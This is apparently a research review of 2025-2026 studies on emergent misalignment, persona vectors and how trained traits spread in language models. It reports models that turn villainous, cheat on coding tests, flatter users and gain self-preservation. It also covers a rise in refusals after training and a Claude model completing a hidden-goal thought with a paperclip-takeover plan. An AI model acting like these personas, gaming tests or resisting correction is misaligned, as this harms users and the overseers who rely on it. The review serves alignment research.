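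Soligo and colleagues found that both tests worked. A direction from one misaligned model also improved models trained on other datasets, and directions from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features people can often interpret. They trained it on the model underlying GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. One of these features is the pattern mentioned earlier, which makes a model less aligned when researchers turn it up and more aligned when they turn it down. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, among them a Nazi war criminal and a villain in fan fiction. The full paper, *Persona Features Control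 Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that the feature sometimes signalled misalignment before any appeared in the model's answers.

A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most is normally active at the start of every assistant reply and seems to represent ChatGPT's usual clear, practical tone. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. But turning down such features in the original model made it misaligned only to a limited extent, and turning down this one made its answers whimsical. Good and bad therefore do not behave like two ends of a single scale, so evidence that bad traits cluster is only indirect evidence that good ones do.

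### Is there one direction or several?

Several studies from 2026 support the idea that a shared direction exists before the harmful training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identifies features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Turning up a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) traces the direction to particular attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Three of the five most important heads were the same in models trained on medicine, finance and sport. Restoring the original output of all five reduced misalignment in the finance model from 50.7% to 12.5%, although the final test used only nine prompts.

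Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted a small set of directions from an ordinary model by having it read the same text attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so this method does not separate that behaviour from the broader misalignment. The study used one model, and its educational control failed because answers were judged no better after training on code with an educational purpose than after training on the ordinary insecure code.

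In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B into another that shared only its pre-training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. This is good evidence that the direction has some effect, but the effect is small. Removing a model's own direction after it was trained on medical advice cut its misalignment from 21% to 10%, so about half of the bad behaviour did not depend on that direction.

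Drake and Eberstadt also tried steering a model away from the direction while it trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. This may be because the weights had to move further towards the direction to offset the steering and fit the data.

The strongest evidence against a universal direction comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). They compared the directions of models trained on advice, on code, and on replies in which the assistant says it has unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice and statements of taste as code without changing the content.

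| Training data of the two models | Model family | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and medical advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

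In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. The earlier finding of high similarity thus seems to hold for advice or conversation data but not for code. Directions can also differ because of style. In Llama models, the direction from bad medical advice is almost at right angles to one from replies that swear but are otherwise helpful. The models trained on swearing insult users but mostly remain useful to them.

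Li and colleagues also found that they could predict which questions would bring out bad answers. They measured how far each question was from the training data in the original model's activations. The further away the question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. When they instead prompted a model to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero.

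They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil persona. That seems right if such a persona should appear equally everywhere. But the result is also compatible with a broad bad trait that activates more easily when a question resembles the training data, and the cases where the directions agree still need an explanation. Most of this evidence fits a picture of several overlapping bad characters, some of which share a direction.

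*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a rival explanation, in which fine-tuning removes the controls that post-training added and the model goes back to imitating the internet. This may be part of what happens, but it cannot be all of it, because models without post-training also become misaligned when researchers fine-tune them on insecure code.

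Models may also recover less easily than they first appeared to. OpenAI reported that training on 120 examples of secure code returned the insecure-code model to 0% misalignment. This suggested that good behaviour is a stable state to which models readily return. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B similarly recovered after 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They tested only one model, and OpenAI used code, so its result may survive the same check. Until someone does that check, fast recovery is weak evidence that models strongly tend to return to good behaviour.

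### Unpopular tastes

The high similarity between bad medical advice and unpopular tastes is odd, because the advice can kill people and a fondness for bad recorder playing harms nobody. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that several models became misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, though the dataset contained nothing obviously harmful. Variations on the data suggested that the unpopularity of the preferences was the cause.

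A model may therefore track what people disapprove of as well as what hurts them. The two go together in most human writing, so separating them would do little to help a model predict that writing. Alternatively, the model may have learned to play an insincere character who says the opposite of what a sensible person would say, and it may keep playing that character when asked about money and marriage. People who announce terrible taste online are often joking or trying to annoy someone, and several of the features that OpenAI linked to misalignment respond to sarcasm, satire and deliberately bad advice.

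Other harmless data can have the same effect even when people don't disapprove of it. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, also by Betley and colleagues, describes a model trained on innocent personal facts that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as a love of Wagner. The model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Loving Wagner isn't a sign of bad character, so the facts must have had this effect because together they identified Hitler.

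Researchers could separate the effects of harm and disapproval by comparing models trained on writing from societies that condemn different things. They could pre-train one model on modern writing and another on writing from a different culture or an earlier century, then fine-tune both on a harmless habit that only one of the two societies condemned, such as playing cards on a Sunday in the case of older texts. If the model trained on old texts began recommending fraud and cruelty and the modern one did not, that would be strong evidence that the cluster follows disapproval. The reverse experiment would use a harmful practice that the older texts accept, such as sending small children to work in mills. If both models then began recommending fraud and cruelty, the one trained on old texts would have learned something about harm beyond the opinions of its period. Models trained only on old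 texts would have to be fairly small, but the test may be feasible because Turner and colleagues found the effect in a model with half a billion parameters.

Some indirect evidence comes from varying the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from an internet forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but readers also downvote answers for being wrong or dangerous. Even the upvoted answers caused some misalignment, so part of the effect may come from almost any fine-tuning that weakens earlier training. Vetter and colleagues tested whether human-written text causes misalignment. They concluded that relevant content alone is not enough, and that the structure of the replies or the phrasing typical of language models is also important.

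If the cluster does follow disapproval, that would strengthen the worry that models give too much weight to social consensus. Models would also have little to guide them on questions where people have not yet formed an opinion.

### What a stereotyped villain reveals about values

The misaligned models behave like stereotypical villains. They admire dictators, recommend fraud and say that women should support men. Betley and colleagues doubt that the models have goals, partly because they behaved much the same whether the prompt said they would gain or lose points. Soligo's slides describe the behaviour as obvious and not deceptive, and so not very dangerous in itself.

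Even so, a caricature contains a good deal of moral knowledge. The model had already learned, without being told, that someone who hides security flaws might also be sexist or give dangerous medical advice. This counts against the idea that developers must specify separately whether each value is good or bad. In the budget example, it suggests that a model with a good character is unlikely to give honesty or health a negative weight.

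It gives very little information about the size of the weights. The usual test counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment, so a model could move a long way from one sister's priorities towards the other's, or well past either, without producing any misaligned answers. For the same reason, a result of 0% misaligned answers after retraining does not show that a model has recovered its earlier balance of values.

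Turner and colleagues recognize part of this problem and suggest measuring honesty, malice and respect for social norms separately. That would show which bad traits change together, but not how a model weighs safety against independence. To test precision, researchers would have to train a model on advice that is decent but slightly unbalanced. For example, doctors in the training data could always give a little too much weight to safety over what their patients wanted. Researchers could then check whether the model became equally protective when people asked about their savings, their children or a climbing holiday. If it did, the relative importance a model gives to different values would cluster too, and a small mistake in one subject would spread to the others.

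## Experiments that train models on good behaviour

In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI published the best evidence so far that good behaviour can spread through a model, much as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. They had a language model write conversations in twelve fields, including medicine, law and creative writing. Each conversation tested one of fifteen traits, which ranged from familiar ones, such as truthfulness and fairness, to more unusual ones, such as "anti-hierarchy governance", which means resisting decisions that rest on prestige or dominance. They steered the conversations towards hard cases, in which values compete or the facts are uncertain, so that a model could not do well just by refusing or being pleasant. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer.

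They then gave two copies of the same model equal amounts of reinforcement learning. One copy, the baseline, trained only on OpenAI's usual mixture of tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with the new conversations and rewarded the model for meeting those conversations' criteria. Any difference between the two copies should come from that 5%.

Researchers had built the 53 tests mentioned earlier independently of the new conversations. The model improved on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the large number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. Sixteen of the tests used real conversations from OpenAI's products, and the model improved on 14 of those, though by only 3.6 points on average. The improvement on real conversations makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to behave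 well when it noticed a test.

In another run, the new conversations were all about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health and got significantly worse on one. On coding tasks that are impossible to do honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a general test of misalignment, it improved only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance. A model trained on everything except health and science also gave better health advice. Learning to give careful medical advice does not teach a model to program, so the drop in cheating suggests that the training changed something more general than medical skill.

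The improvement depended more on the rewards than on the conversations. With the original rewards, the model improved on seven of ten representative tests. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead, it did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

### What kind of improvement this was

Most of these tests measure whether a model lies, cheats, sabotages or gives dangerous advice, so the gains are mainly evidence about valence. The test that comes closest to measuring value precision scores compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. On prompts that both models answered, the score rose only from 0.792 to 0.808, although it was already high.

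Training made the model more cautious. It refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models on prompts that neither refused. Scores still rose on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, seven of those twenty tests measure traits the model had trained on directly. On the other thirteen, the average gain was 0.061. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning fell by 0.003, and the score on a test of scheming rose by 0.002. The model refused more often on both tests, so any improvement in its overall results on them may come largely from declining the task. Refusing can be the right response to an invitation to scheme, but it is a cruder change than becoming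 more honest while doing the task.

The seven directly tested traits include corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, which could be a safeguard if a model's other values are wrong. Its score rose from 0.264 to 0.468. It was the lowest of the seven before training and tied for lowest afterwards with openness about assumptions and uncertainty. The order of the other traits did not change. Training seems to have raised all seven traits without evening them out much, though each trait has its own criteria, so a low score may just mean a harder test.

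The model had been rewarded for all seven, so these gains do not show that training some good traits improves others. A more direct test would be to train on fourteen of the traits and measure the fifteenth. Corrigibility would be a good trait to leave out, because decent people differ widely in how readily they accept correction. If it still rose to the level that developers want, that would be evidence about value precision as well as valence.

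### Does the good behaviour last?

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to push the model back towards bad behaviour. A prompt that told it to give poor medical guidance cut the baseline model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model trained on good traits fell less, from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that asked for careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the training seems to have made the model resist bad instructions specifically.

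The researchers then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, as in the emergent misalignment experiments. Its medical answers got much worse, but its score on the general test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, since the other model had not been through any. They also warn that training could entrench an undesirable persona. Persistence is useful if a model's values are right, but it makes slightly wrong values harder to correct.

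### Weak correlations between tests

The average correlation of 0.107 between alignment tests, mentioned earlier, comes from 33 tests run on 13 OpenAI models. With a correlation that low, scores on one test account for only about 1% of the variation in scores on another. The average drops to 0.063 after adjusting for the models' general ability. Some pairs of tests correlate strongly, but EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure cheating, do not.

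The training improved results on 44 of 53 tests. One kind of training can improve many traits at once even though a model's score on one trait does little to predict its score on another. In the same way, a good teacher can raise a whole class's marks in French and mathematics while the best pupils in one subject are still not the best in the other. A developer who finds that a model is honest therefore still has to test whether it is corrigible.

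Owain Evans expects good and bad behaviour to generalize in much the same way. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in the summer of 2026, he predicts that training a misaligned model on a narrow set of ethical examples would make it more ethical in other contexts. But he thinks developers will still need a complex training process, because they want "a very particular form of alignment". Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for instance, which runs to about 100 pages, Claude should be ethical but also very receptive to what users want. Almost any departure from such a standard is a failure, and with a billion users even a rare failure would harm many people.

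Evans also doubts that the training text contains a character with the right values for an AI to copy. Human characters do not have to decide how an assistant used by a billion people should balance its users' wishes against the law or the interests of strangers, so a model may not get its values right by adopting a whole human-like persona. Even so, when the interviewer, Qureshi (2026), suggested that Evans did not have high hopes for using this kind of generalization in alignment, Evans disagreed. He thinks developers would be in a better position if they understood which data produce which characters.

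### Training one trait at a time

OpenAI's researchers rewarded many good traits together, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributed. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised one trait at a time and measured how the others changed. They studied 24 traits in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the same model before post-training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. To raise a trait, they told the model in its prompt to show the trait, put eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 50 examples, or rewarded the trait with reinforcement learning. They did not use every method on every model.

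Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. The researchers converted each score s to

ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)),

which stretches the two ends of the scale. A rise from 90 to 99 counts for nearly as much as a rise from 50 to 90. The spillover from trait A to trait B is then

S(A→B) = (average for B after raising A − average for B before) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the converted scores for B. A spillover of 0.5 therefore means that B rose by half a standard deviation.

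The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the trait the researchers were trying to raise (a median ratio of 0.27). This figure ignores direction. Some traits improved, some got worse, and some of the movement had nothing to do with the trait in question, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of any improvement carries over to other good traits.

Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits to see which ones moved together. They found three factors, which together account for about half of the variation. If goodness were a single quantity in these models, one factor should have captured most of the pattern, with kindness and honesty at one end and narcissism and spite at the other. The numbers in the table are loadings, which run from −1 to 1 and show how strongly a trait moves with each factor.

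| Factor | Traits that rise with it | Traits that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), taste for risk (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) | |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), caring about animals (0.59), virtue ethics (0.50) | Punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44) |
| 3 | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), duty-based ethics (0.75) | |

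So warmth and honesty vary separately in these models, as they do in people. A kind person may still tell comforting lies. Training that makes a model warmer could leave its honesty mostly unchanged. Self-preservation, one of the traits that matter most for safety, did not clearly belong to any of the three factors.

The same three factors appeared in all three models, but the exact number is uncertain. A standard test supported three factors for the two Qwen models and four for Nemotron. When the researchers used only the runs that fine-tuned a model to show more of a trait, the test supported one or two, though there were at most 18 such runs per model. They also rotated the factors to make them easier to interpret, using a method that tends to split one broad factor into several narrower ones. A modest general factor of goodness could therefore still exist, although the results count against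 one that explains nearly everything.

### Good traits that raised bad ones

Fine-tuning on a good trait sometimes made a bad one worse. Averaged over the three models, training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, training on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56, and training on duty-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57. Each of these increases occurred in all three models.

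Training on virtue ethics made the models more spiteful. This is particularly odd because the factor analysis puts virtue ethics and spitefulness at opposite ends of the same factor, meaning that across all the runs spitefulness tended to fall when virtue ethics rose. Other effects ran in only one direction. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, whereas training on narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Knowing which traits go together is therefore not enough to predict what training on one of them will do.

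Hunter and colleagues also tested whether training a model on one trait changes its other traits in line with how traits correlate in people, as one might expect if models learn whole characters from human writing. Predictions from human psychology correlated with the fine-tuning results at 0.32, but for cooperation the correlation was −0.44, so those predictions were mostly in the wrong direction. They conclude that the persona account of Marks and colleagues is right in its general direction but leaves a lot out.

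The results for cooperation also show how an average can mislead. The table lists four of the spillovers for cooperation, first as measured and then with signs adjusted so that positive numbers mean improvement.

| Trait measured after training on cooperation | Measured change | Change for the better |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 | −0.84 |
| Punitiveness | +0.62 | −0.62 |
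| Agreeableness | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Caring about the user | −0.52 | −0.52 |

Suppose that a developer tests these four traits and sixteen others, and that each of the sixteen improves by 0.25. The sixteen gains are invented, but the four losses are real. The average change is

(16 × 0.25 − 2.50) / 20 = +0.075.

The model has improved on average and on 80% of the tests, close to the 83% in OpenAI's experiment. But it is also much more willing to help people hurt each other. As in the budget example, one large loss can outweigh many small gains. So the three tests on which OpenAI's model got significantly worse deserve at least as much attention as the 44 on which it improved.

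### How much of this is drift

Some of the spillover occurs no matter which trait the researchers train. Hunter and colleagues call this drift and measure it, for each trait, as the average effect of training on all the others. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the differences between the model and its version before post-training. Fine-tuning seems to undo some of the post-training that made the model a considerate assistant.

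Drift probably explains much of the apparent damage from cooperation training. Care for the user fell by an average of 0.52 across the three models after that training, which is less than the usual drop in Qwen3.5-9B. Compliance with harmful requests rose by more than usual, so cooperation itself may have contributed to that rise. The fall in care is weak evidence that cooperation and unkindness are linked inside the model, and better evidence that good behaviour from post-training is easy to weaken.

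To estimate the effect of training itself, the researchers also fine-tuned each model three times on data that targeted no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. OpenAI's experiment was better protected against such drift because the usual training tasks made up 95% of the mixture and the baseline went through the same kind of training.

Each combination of trait, method and model was run only once. The cases where training a good trait raised a bad one are the most striking out of hundreds of pairs, so some of those effects would probably shrink in a second run. One language model did nearly all the scoring, although a second one agreed with it closely on a sample of 1,200 answers.

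The fine-tuning results also don't show how assistants change when someone makes them kinder. In both post-trained models, fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness, care for the user or care for animals by the required minimum, so the researchers excluded those runs. The models may already have been close to the highest kindness the tests could measure. The remaining runs on these models show how they change when trained to be cooperative or to take risks.

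### Good values and flattery

Several studies with other training data found that kindness can turn into sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on fifteen values, one at a time. They used existing datasets to find pairs of answers in which only one expressed the value, then trained the model to prefer that answer. They also prompted the model to express the value.

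Training models on one value also strengthened related values, so training on justice also brought out fairness. Training on positive values such as honesty and empathy made models refuse more unsafe requests, which fits the idea that good traits cluster. But training on creativity reduced refusals, even more than training on deception or violence did. Creativity is good in most people, but a model trained to value it highly may be more likely to treat a dangerous request as an interesting project.

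Training on any of the fifteen values, including deception and violence, made the models more empathetic and validating in tone. Since values as different as honesty and violence had this effect, the models probably learned the tone from warm, reassuring answers throughout the datasets rather than from the values themselves. Arora and colleagues treat the change as a sign of sycophancy, but validation is not always a fault. It is kind to tell a grieving man that his sadness makes sense, but it could be fatal to tell him the same about his plan to stop taking his heart medicine.

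Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, in which a model accepts a claim it should have corrected or questioned. They first looked at three datasets of human judgments about pairs of answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. When they did prefer it, agreement was often appropriate, so human raters do not simply teach models to flatter.

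The researchers then asked a language model to write grading rules for twenty values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules got the value badly wrong. The rules for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also wrote rules that favoured the opposite of each value, and they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set. On average, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time with the rules that emphasized the value and 36.9% with the opposite rules. The gap for supportiveness was about twice as large.

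The effects are small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce sycophancy. Twenty values chosen at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. But this is a clear example of good valence without value precision, because supportiveness is a good trait and the rules gave comfort too much weight against truth. The average gap also grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to nearly 3 points after 1,000, so harder optimization made the error matter more.

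### Helpfulness and compassion for animals

Helpfulness training can also weaken a value that its examples seldom mention. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, took a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, it scored 35.7%. After fine-tuning on the same number of coding examples, it scored 65.2%, which is not a significant change. With reinforcement learning, both scores were much lower, at 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding.

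One test question comes from a farmer whose land has been overrun by wild horses. The model trained on helpfulness recommended culling and fencing, included a budget for shooting the horses from the air, and did not mention their suffering. The model trained on coding also described culling as probably the most effective option, but it mentioned the difficulty of killing the horses humanely and suggested fertility control and adoption. The first answer is not malicious, so a test for malice would not have flagged it.

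The helpfulness training may have made the model worse overall, not just less compassionate. Its score on the test's control questions fell from 56% to 22%, while the coding model's rose to 78%. The reinforcement learning runs are hard to compare because the two subjects used different reward models. Without a third subject, such as mathematics, it is also unclear whether helpfulness training is unusually harmful to compassion or coding training is unusually safe. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

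If the loss of compassion is real, the model would have lost one particular value while staying broadly helpful, which is closer to the failure Yudkowsky described than stereotyped villainy is. But the model learned compassion from a small set of texts late in training, so that value may have been unusually easy to lose. Boredom and friendship appear throughout human writing and are probably harder to dislodge. The values most at risk are likely those that developers add late and users rarely bring up.

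## How models represent personas and values internally

Training experiments show which traits change together, but not why. One explanation is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects the Assistant, with all its traits, from the characters a language model learned to simulate in pre-training.

### Why one trait brings others with it

In the strictest version of the idea, fine-tuning works like weighing evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being decent and 1% to it being malicious. A malicious assistant would give a particular piece of dangerous medical advice half the time, and a decent one would give it by mistake 1% of the time. One training example with this advice multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises its probability from 1% to 34%. A second example raises it to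 96%. Although both examples were about medicine, the higher probability of malice also applies when the Assistant gives advice about money or marriage. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

The same arithmetic shows what training leaves unchanged. Suppose the language model assigns some probability to the Assistant being more like the sister who puts her father's safety first, and some to it being more like the one who puts his independence first. An example in which the Assistant comforts a grieving widow doesn't change the odds between them, because both sisters are equally likely to have written it. A million such examples would bring the probability that the Assistant is kind close to 1 but still leave those odds unchanged. Only examples on which the sisters would disagree can change them. So the persona selection model predicts that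 valence spreads easily, but it gives no reason to expect value precision to spread too, unless the kind characters in the training text also tend to have the right priorities.

### How to compute and compare persona vectors

Researchers can check parts of this account by looking for traits inside the model. A persona vector is a direction that tracks a character trait, and the method is much the same as for misalignment directions. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, computed one for altruism in the small model Qwen 2.5-7B:

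1. They had another model write 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as giving to charity and helping a coworker.
2. They put one of ten instructions in front of each dilemma, five that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged the opposite, and collected the answers.
3. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. They kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.
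4. They averaged Qwen's activations at layer 20 over each remaining answer, then subtracted the average for the selfish answers from the average for the altruistic ones.

To test the vector, they had the model play the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. The model gave $15 on average without the vector, and up to $55 when they added three times the vector to its activations. Subtracting the vector had weak and erratic effects, and subtracting a lot of it made the model more generous again, so selfishness may not simply be the opposite direction from altruism.

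To compare two vectors **u** and **v**, researchers calculate their cosine similarity,

**u**·**v** / (|**u**| |**v**|),

where |**u**| is the length of **u**. If vectors had only two numbers each, kindness might be (3, 4), honesty (4, 3) and thrift (4, −3), all of length 5. The similarity of kindness and honesty would then be (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and that of kindness and thrift would be (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and two random directions among so many are almost always close to 0.

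Some pairs of traits have a similarity far from 0. *PERSONA* (2026) reports 0.75 for calm and dependable and 0.64 for outgoing and careless, and attributes both to cultural stereotypes in the training text. However, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compares vectors for the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality, and finds an average similarity of about 0.09 in one model. This means the five vectors don't all point in roughly the same direction, but it is compatible with bundles of traits, because strong positive and negative similarities can cancel out in an average.

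### What post-training has to choose from

If post-training selects a character, the model should already represent that character's traits before post-training starts. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. They computed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at each stage. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest ones had a similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions, but they could still steer the finished assistant. Evil was close to full strength early on, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

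Other studies also suggest that post-trained models draw on what they learned in pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that researchers can read emotions from a model's activations just as accurately before post-training as after it. Marks and colleagues give two examples from the behaviour of Claude models. A model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Claude Opus 4, given the start of a thought about hiding a secret goal, completed it with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded either reply, but both make sense if the models were drawing on characters from their training text.

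However, putting good values into pre-training isn't enough to make a model act on them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers tried to build the desired values into a persona from the start of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training.

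The persona selection model also implies that training on examples that reveal a character should change a model more than training on examples that merely contain mistakes. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil assistant, then trained two models on the answers. These models became much more malicious than models trained on incorrect advice, which showed almost no malice. Training on the incorrect advice lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while training on the evil answers left them unchanged. The evil answers also shifted the models' activations further along a persona vector for evil, and larger shifts correlated with more evil behaviour.

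This fits the theory, but it is not a clean test, because the evil answers were openly malicious and so contained more bad behaviour to copy as well as a clearer character. It is also odd that incorrect advice led to almost no malice, since Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time from models trained on bad advice. The two teams used different data, though, and Su and colleagues counted only answers that showed clear intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts. Su and colleagues describe their evidence from persona vectors as correlational.

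One experiment suggests that the Assistant character may not fully explain a model's behavior, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that the model was not writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model prefers, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message instead of replying to it, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model gave the two outcomes of such flips roughly equal probability.

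Marks and colleagues, like Evans, doubt that the training text contains a character with every value developers want. Few stories, for example, feature someone who is comfortable with being switched off or rewritten. They recommend writing such characters and adding them to the training data. These values would require a new combination of traits, so developers couldn't rely on existing clusters of traits to get the details right.

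### The structure of human impressions

The most detailed comparison between traits in a model and traits in people comes from Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They started with 77 million ratings that volunteers had given fictional characters in an online quiz, on scales such as cowardly to brave. For every pair of traits, they calculated how strongly the two go together across 2,000 characters. They then computed vectors for 385 of the traits in Qwen 2.5-7B and calculated how similar each pair of vectors was.

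The two sets of results correlated at 0.77, and still at 0.71 without the pairs of traits that people treat as near synonyms. The prompts told the model to be a well-known character, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, and the name might have helped the model reproduce what people think of that character. On a smaller set of traits, leaving out the names lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64, so most of the match doesn't depend on the names.

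Two axes accounted for 59% of the variation among the model's trait vectors. The larger axis (37%) is intellectual and runs from ignorant, vague and lazy to knowledgeable, precise and diligent. The other (22%) is social and runs from cold and cruel to warm and kind. Psychologists found the same two axes in people's impressions of each other in 1968. A character in this model can therefore be good in at least two broad ways, and can have one without the other, for example by being brilliant and cruel. This fits the behavioural experiments of Hunter and colleagues, in which no single factor of goodness explained most of the changes.

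The number of important axes varies between models. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) examines how three models represent 275 roles. Four axes account for 70% of the variation in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for models with thousands of dimensions. But the two sisters would both score high on warmth and competence, so the difference between them probably lies in the variation that the largest axes leave out.

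### Why human-like structure is not the same as good values

A model could perfectly reproduce the human pattern of correlations between traits and still have terrible values. A correlation between kindness and patience means that kinder characters tend to be more patient, but it doesn't show how kind any particular character is. If every character in the quiz became 20 points crueller, all the correlations would stay the same. Writing a convincing nurse requires the same pattern as writing a convincing gangster, so finding the pattern in a model doesn't show which of them the Assistant resembles.

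The pattern can also be wrong about people. Geng and colleagues stress that their human data record shared impressions rather than the characters' actual traits. If people tend to imagine outgoing characters as careless, a model may learn that link whether or not it is true. A developer who then trains the model to be more outgoing could make it less careful.

People also form impressions partly from how someone talks, which can be a poor guide to how they act. Geng and colleagues used their vectors to estimate the personalities of 256 characters from quoted dialogue. The estimates had a median correlation of 0.33 with human ratings across traits. They were wrong when a character's speech didn't match the rest of their personality. For instance, Robin Hood's friend Little John was rated cold and self-interested because his lines are blunt, although people see him as a warm companion. An AI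 system that sounds kind but acts badly would cause the opposite error, which is more dangerous.

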